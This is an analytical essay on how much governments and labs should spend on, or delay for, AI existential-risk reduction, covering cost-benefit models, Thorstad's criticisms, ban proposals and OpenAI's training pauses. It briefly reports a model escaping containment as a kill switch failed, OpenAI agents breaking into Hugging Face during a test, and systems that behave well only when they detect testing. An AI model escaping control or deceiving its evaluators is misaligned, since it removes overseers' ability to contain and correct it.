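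In the corrected model, even a 10% risk from AI would justify no spending if the value were a tenth as large. But asteroid budgets show what governments choose to spend, which can be the wrong amount. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of US adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests the public may struggle to judge such small probabilities, and expects this to be worse for AI, where the probability is itself disputed.

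Chevalier also points out that a country's spending to reduce the risk from asteroids or AI protects other countries too, so each country has a reason to let others pay. The US and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence. With AI, some countries might go further and take more risks while others hold back.

### What a dollar of safety research buys

For a population *N* and a value of life *L*, a programme that costs *C* pays for itself if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least

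$$\Delta p=\frac{C}{N\,L}$$

If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, spending $100 billion is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 chance in 34,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would reduce the risk by only about 0.001 points, so optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that the package would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. Even when they use a low value of life and discount the benefits steeply for the delay, they put the benefit to Americans at $646 billion, about 80% of it for people already alive.

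Their package removes more than 20 times as much risk per dollar as Jones assumes, though it targets a broader range of risks. Their evidence for the 0.1-point reduction is a thought experiment in which they imagine many versions of the world that fit what we know today. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest goes to pandemics, where people have a better idea of what works. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 65,000.

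Some spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* notes that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. The commenter fears that if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year, the world could be in more danger than if it had spent nothing. Jones's calculation leaves out this possibility because, on his curve, more spending never raises the risk.

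More elaborate models have the same problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a lab that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In one scenario this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, but Gan bases the effect on judgements about risk, not measurements. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the probability of catastrophe is as low as LeCun's estimate. Their calculation assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so it gives a ceiling on what safety is worth and can't be used to set a budget for research that might fail.

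Another commenter on the same post notes that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than $10 million. To save lives at that price, $100 billion of safety spending would have to lower the risk of extinction for eight billion people by 0.25 percentage points. That is a serious challenge for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. It matters less to a government deciding how to protect its own citizens, because governments already spend millions of dollars per life saved on road safety and clean air.

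### Does a 1% risk make this a "Pascal's mugging"?

In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You don't believe it, so the stranger keeps raising the offer until the promised sum, multiplied by the tiny probability that you will get it, exceeds what is in your wallet. If you always follow expected value, you hand the wallet over. Some critics suspect that arguments about extinction work the same way, by describing a loss so large that even a tiny probability of it would justify acting.

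Jones's argument doesn't justify huge spending on tiny risks, because the possible loss is limited. At $10 million each, all American lives together are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth $34 million, a modest sum for a government. At a risk of 0.1%, the optimal spending is zero even in his uncorrected model.

The mugging becomes a real problem when the sum includes everyone who might ever live. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an estimate by Nick Bostrom that assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that assumption, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. At $10 million per life, that would be a quadrillion dollars, or more than 30 years of US output.

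A 1% probability is also not tiny by the standards of public policy. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average American has about a 1% risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, which they say is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The $100 billion has to lower the probability by 1 in 34,000, which isn't far from the 1-in-10,000 risks that workers accept for higher pay.

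A milder version of the worry does apply at 1%. People can say "surely at least 1%" about many speculative dangers without much evidence. If each justified spending 5% of the country's output, 20 of them would use up all of it. Anyone who wants to spend large sums on reducing AI risk therefore needs reasons to think that the 1% estimate for AI is better supported than the others.

### Thorstad's criticisms

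Thorstad, who also reviewed Carlsmith's argument, thinks such calculations often greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. His first criticism is that they treat a change in total risk over a very long period as small. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction has to fall to about two in a million per century, but many people who make these calculations put this century's risk at 15–20%.

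Thorstad's second criticism is that saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would, in their most favourable model, cost between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad reworked this estimate with a 20% risk of extinction from all causes every century, and the cost rose to between $50 and $200. His third criticism is that these estimates assume a large and stable population, when there is a significant chance that the population will shrink.

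In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad takes the second point further. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *c* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

$$c\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

which at a risk of 20% is only four centuries' worth. Removing this century's risk entirely would add just one more century's worth, because the danger returns in the next. Reducing today's risk has enormous value only if humanity is in a "time of perils" that will soon end, and he doubts that it is.

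Thorstad criticizes people who count the distant future, so most of his argument doesn't apply to Jones, whose main results count nobody born later. But Jones does assume a time of perils, in which the danger comes once and then disappears. If AI instead posed a 10% risk in each of the following three decades, the 30 years he values would shrink to about 26 expected years. His figure for the value of life would fall by about a seventh, a much smaller change than the correction for units. The larger effect would be that people had to keep paying for safety after the first ten years.

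Defenders of the longtermist calculations reply that nobody should be so sure that humanity won't last. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the future could still be very valuable despite Thorstad's corrections. A government that wants its citizens to accept the spending doesn't need to settle this question, as long as the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify it.

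### When safety means slowing down

Jones treats safety as something people can buy while AI development continues. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, objects that the only known way to reduce the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. Lashkari likewise notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Reducing the risk would then mean waiting for or giving up some of AI's benefits, as well as spending money.

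Jones had already studied that trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagined that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should accept a 33% risk of extinction in exchange for the growth. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well would gain little from consuming more and could lose the rest of their lives.

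If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk for cautious people would rise from 4% to 25% or more, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. This is because a selfish person cares about their total risk of death, and doesn't much mind whether it comes from cancer or AI. The result depends heavily on that selfishness, because extinction would kill everyone else too.

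Somebody who would accept a 25% risk for a much longer life should still pay a lot to lower it to 24%. But they should be more reluctant to reduce the risk by delaying AI, since in Jones's scenario people would go on dying of diseases that AI could have cured.

### Current spending

Worldwide spending on reducing existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese in DT Next's *Future-proofing*. He used grant databases, which wouldn't normally include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so the true total was probably higher. Spending has probably grown since.

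| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Estimated worldwide spending on existential risk from AI, 2024 | $0.1 billion |
| Jones's simple rule at a 1% risk, with all ten years of cost counted | $56 billion |
| Amount Jones called "straightforward to justify" in his slides | $100 billion |
| 1% of US output | $310 billion |
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | Up to $740 billion |

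The last row adds up company plans reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Some of that money will go on things other than AI, but the total is more than 7,000 times McAleese's estimate. The industry could pay for a much larger safety effort, since one per cent of the four companies' planned spending would be $7.4 billion. The gap doesn't by itself prove that safety gets too little, because data centres are expensive and researchers are comparatively cheap.

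Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give the exact right number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim requires much weaker assumptions than his percentages do. An extra $1 billion a year, roughly ten times McAleese's total, would pay for itself if each year's spending reduced a 1% risk by one part in 34,000. With Chevalier's much lower value of life, the reduction would have to be about one part in 2,600.

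## Spend a third on safety, or stop: two proposals for acting before the answer is known

Charles Jones tried to derive a safety budget from the size of the risk. Two groups of scientists and public figures, both including Geoffrey Hinton, have proposed ways to act before anyone knows how large the risk is. One group wants a third of AI research money to go to safety. The other wants a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

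Both proposals go further than the best-known earlier appeal, which committed its signatories to no specific action. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement, quoted in *Affirmative safety* (2024), that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

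### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The paper's 25 authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

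Some of the money would pay for making systems safer, for instance by stopping them from giving false but convincing answers. The rest would pay for finding out how dangerous a system is and for defending against misuse. The authors don't base the one-third figure on an estimate of the risk. They call it comparable to spending on making AI more capable, though a company that gave exactly a third to safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities.

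Safety spending set as a share of the budget grows with the industry, unlike a fixed sum. In 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20% of what it has today is 1.25% of what it will have in four years.

The effect of the spending proposal also depends on where the resources come from. In Gan's reference scenario, a lab uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models, 5% for safety and 45% to serve customers. If the lab raised safety's share to a third of the research total by cutting capabilities research, the most advanced models would improve about 14% more slowly under Gan's assumptions, so the proposal would also be a mild slowdown. If the computing power came from serving customers instead, AI would advance as fast as before.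 Either way, outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because safety research and capabilities research are hard to tell apart.

Besides funding, Bengio and colleagues asked for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Until such rules exist, they said, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which state in advance what they will do if a model proves able to do specific dangerous things.

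### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* notes that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

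The institute had already asked for a six-month pause on advanced AI research in early 2023. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* points out that this request had no effect on the industry's pace. The halt proposed in the new statement has no fixed length and covers less, since companies could still develop useful AI tools that fall short of superintelligence.

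Public support may be the easier condition to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Scientific consensus is much further away, given how strongly Hinton and LeCun disagree. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, so a strict reading could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

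### Sanders's bill and two letters from mathematicians

Senator Bernie Sanders floated a ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation made the risk of extinction front-page news. He objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Three weeks later he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

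The bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who said, speaking only for himself, that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

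Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The wording leaves room for this objection because "exceeds human cognitive ability" could mean beating an average person at most mental tasks or the best experts at all of them, and current models already outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the actual worry, but nobody has a reliable test for it. Bengio and colleagues explain that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out.

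Mathematicians published two easily confused letters that month. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners released a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". According to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026), it is mostly about the harm that mass-produced AI proofs do to mathematics as a human activity. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that it had over 7,000 signatures within a week, but those signatures don't show support for a ban on superintelligence.

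The other letter, dated 16 September, is about existential risk. In it, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society told the society's president that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves, without relying on AI companies. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the warnings as marketing, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control, because fast progress in mathematics doesn't show whether people can contain the AI systems producing it.

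### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice while others argued over a ban. On 18 August 2026 it paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September.

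A research model then escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

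During the second pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). A full safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI treats this as an ideal to work towards, and admits that AI can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

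| Proposal or action | Who acts | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for safety | Companies and public funders | Nothing directly | No end date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Left open | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill | US government | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI | Nothing for superintelligence; new federal rules for the rest |
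| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Some of its own training | OpenAI's decision, after days or weeks |

The pauses were closer to if-then commitments than to a ban. An incident triggered each one, OpenAI used the time to fix particular weaknesses, and it didn't need outside approval to resume work. Sam Altman also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. In July, staff from several companies had asked Washington to support international work on tools that would let the world "pace" AI development, but they had not yet asked for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026).

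### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

People often say that not knowing the risk is itself a reason for caution. An example with invented numbers shows when this is true.

Suppose a new AI system brings a gain of 100 if it works and a loss of 1,000 if it fails, and has a 10% chance of failing. Building it now is worth

$$0.9\times 100-0.1\times 1000=-10$$

Suppose its developers can instead wait and pay 5 for a test that catches 80% of failures and never rejects a good system. If the test finds a fault, they don't build. Only a 2% chance of disaster remains, and the plan is worth

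$$0.9\times 100-0.02\times 1000-5=65$$

Waiting is the better bet because developers who wait unnecessarily can still build later, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Now suppose people could repair most of the damage, so that a failure costs only 100, and that the test catches just 5% of failures. Building now is worth 80, and waiting is worth 75.5. The chance of failure is still 10%, but it no longer pays to wait. In general, testing first beats building now by

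$$p\,c\,L-K$$

where *p* is the chance of failure, *c* the share of failures the test catches, *L* the loss and *K* the cost of testing and waiting. If the test catches nothing, waiting only adds a cost. With the original loss of 1,000, the right choice would then be not to build at all.

Uncertainty about the 10% itself works the same way. Suppose the true chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Building now is still worth −10, as if the developers were sure of 10%. If they could find out which it was, they would build in the first case, for 89, and hold back in the second, for 0, an average of 44.5. Finding out is worth more when the uncertainty is wider, but developers who can't find out gain nothing by waiting.

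The case for delaying AI therefore depends on learning as well as uncertainty, which is why the two proposals work best together. Research money would pay for the test and a ban would provide time to run it, but nobody would learn anything from a ban unless someone used that time. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who left mathematics for AI safety, thinks a treaty to slow AI would do far more in the short term than better mathematical foundations. That is plausible when companies are releasing models faster than anyone can study them.

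*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a safety test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. If a system's risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, passing once raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50% to 82%, and passing twice raises it to 95%. If the two possible risks are instead 10% and 20%, one pass raises that chance only to 53%. Such tests can reveal that a system is very dangerous, but they can't establish that it is safe, and they would fail to catch a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.

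### How much risk is acceptable?

Even a good test is no use until people decide which result is good enough. Russell and his co-authors propose that developers should have to prove that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits", which governments would set, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Developers therefore couldn't go ahead if nobody could tell whether p(doom) was 1% or 20%. If regulators had to prove danger instead, the same uncertainty would prevent them from acting.

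The paper gives no number for the limit, and any strict one would be hard to meet by testing alone. To be 95% sure that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 independent uses without a failure. That is feasible for a medical device, but people might not be able to recover from even one AI takeover, so a safety case has to rely on understanding the system or on showing that it is too weak to do much harm.

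Economic models can produce much looser limits. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a few per cent risk of extinction could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A regulator who used such a figure would accept a higher chance of extinction than any aviation authority would accept of a crash on a single flight. Supporters of the gamble reply that refusing it would also lead to deaths.

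### What waiting costs

Bostrom makes this reply at length. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which he attributes to Russell among others, and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years if it works and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, building it raises life expectancy as long as

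$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, the better question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (2.5% and 0.07%). If the result is negative, the best choice under the model is to launch at once. The formula gives the following delays.

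| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk is 20% | Best wait if it is 50% | Launch once the risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

(The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.)

As in the simpler example, the table shows that the acceptable risk depends on how much safety work achieves. If it achieves almost nothing, launching is the better choice in the model even at a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because we would learn so little by waiting. If it achieves a lot, launching is acceptable only if the chance is no more than a few per cent. In this model, spending that speeds up safety research therefore also lowers the risk we should accept.

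Bostrom's assumed death rate exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He gets 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over 40 remaining years of life, as if a child and a pensioner were equally likely to die next year. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that rate, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his model would be when the risk had fallen to about 6%, instead of 19%.

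The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. He concedes that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining life or immediate death, and his later versions of the model, which allow for this reluctance, recommend somewhat longer waits. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the surgery comparison as an argument for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom does write that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

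His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. This is a good reason not to pause too early. But the plan assumes that the system will stay contained while people examine it, and containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

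### Rivals, enforcement and side effects

A company that stops may let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose a pause would cut a lab's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but a rival whose system carries a 15% risk might build advanced AI first. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one company acting alone can't pause for long.

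Sanders replies that the answer is an agreement with China, and points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Such runs need large data centres, which makes a suspension easier to verify. Better algorithms could make verification harder by letting developers do more with fewer chips. A long pause could also end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when developers applied several years of new algorithms and hardware at once.

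Enforcement could itself concentrate power. If a ban exempted national security, AI work would move to the military, where it would get less public scrutiny and someone would be more likely to use it to seize power. A worldwide ban would need strong monitoring, which a government could use for other purposes. Sanders's complaint about oligarchs is a fair reply, since a few companies already make these decisions without a vote. Bengio and colleagues would limit the danger by applying the strictest rules only to the few most powerful systems and sparing small models and academic research.

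Spending a third on safety avoids most of these problems, but safety research can also make AI more capable, as Gan notes. A method that makes an agent follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, so the extra money could leave less time to find other faults. Binder adds that developers who feel safer may take bigger risks, in which case sharing safety techniques wouldn't always make AI safer. Funders can favour work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous abilities and better containment, but they can't prevent companies from using the results to develop AI faster.
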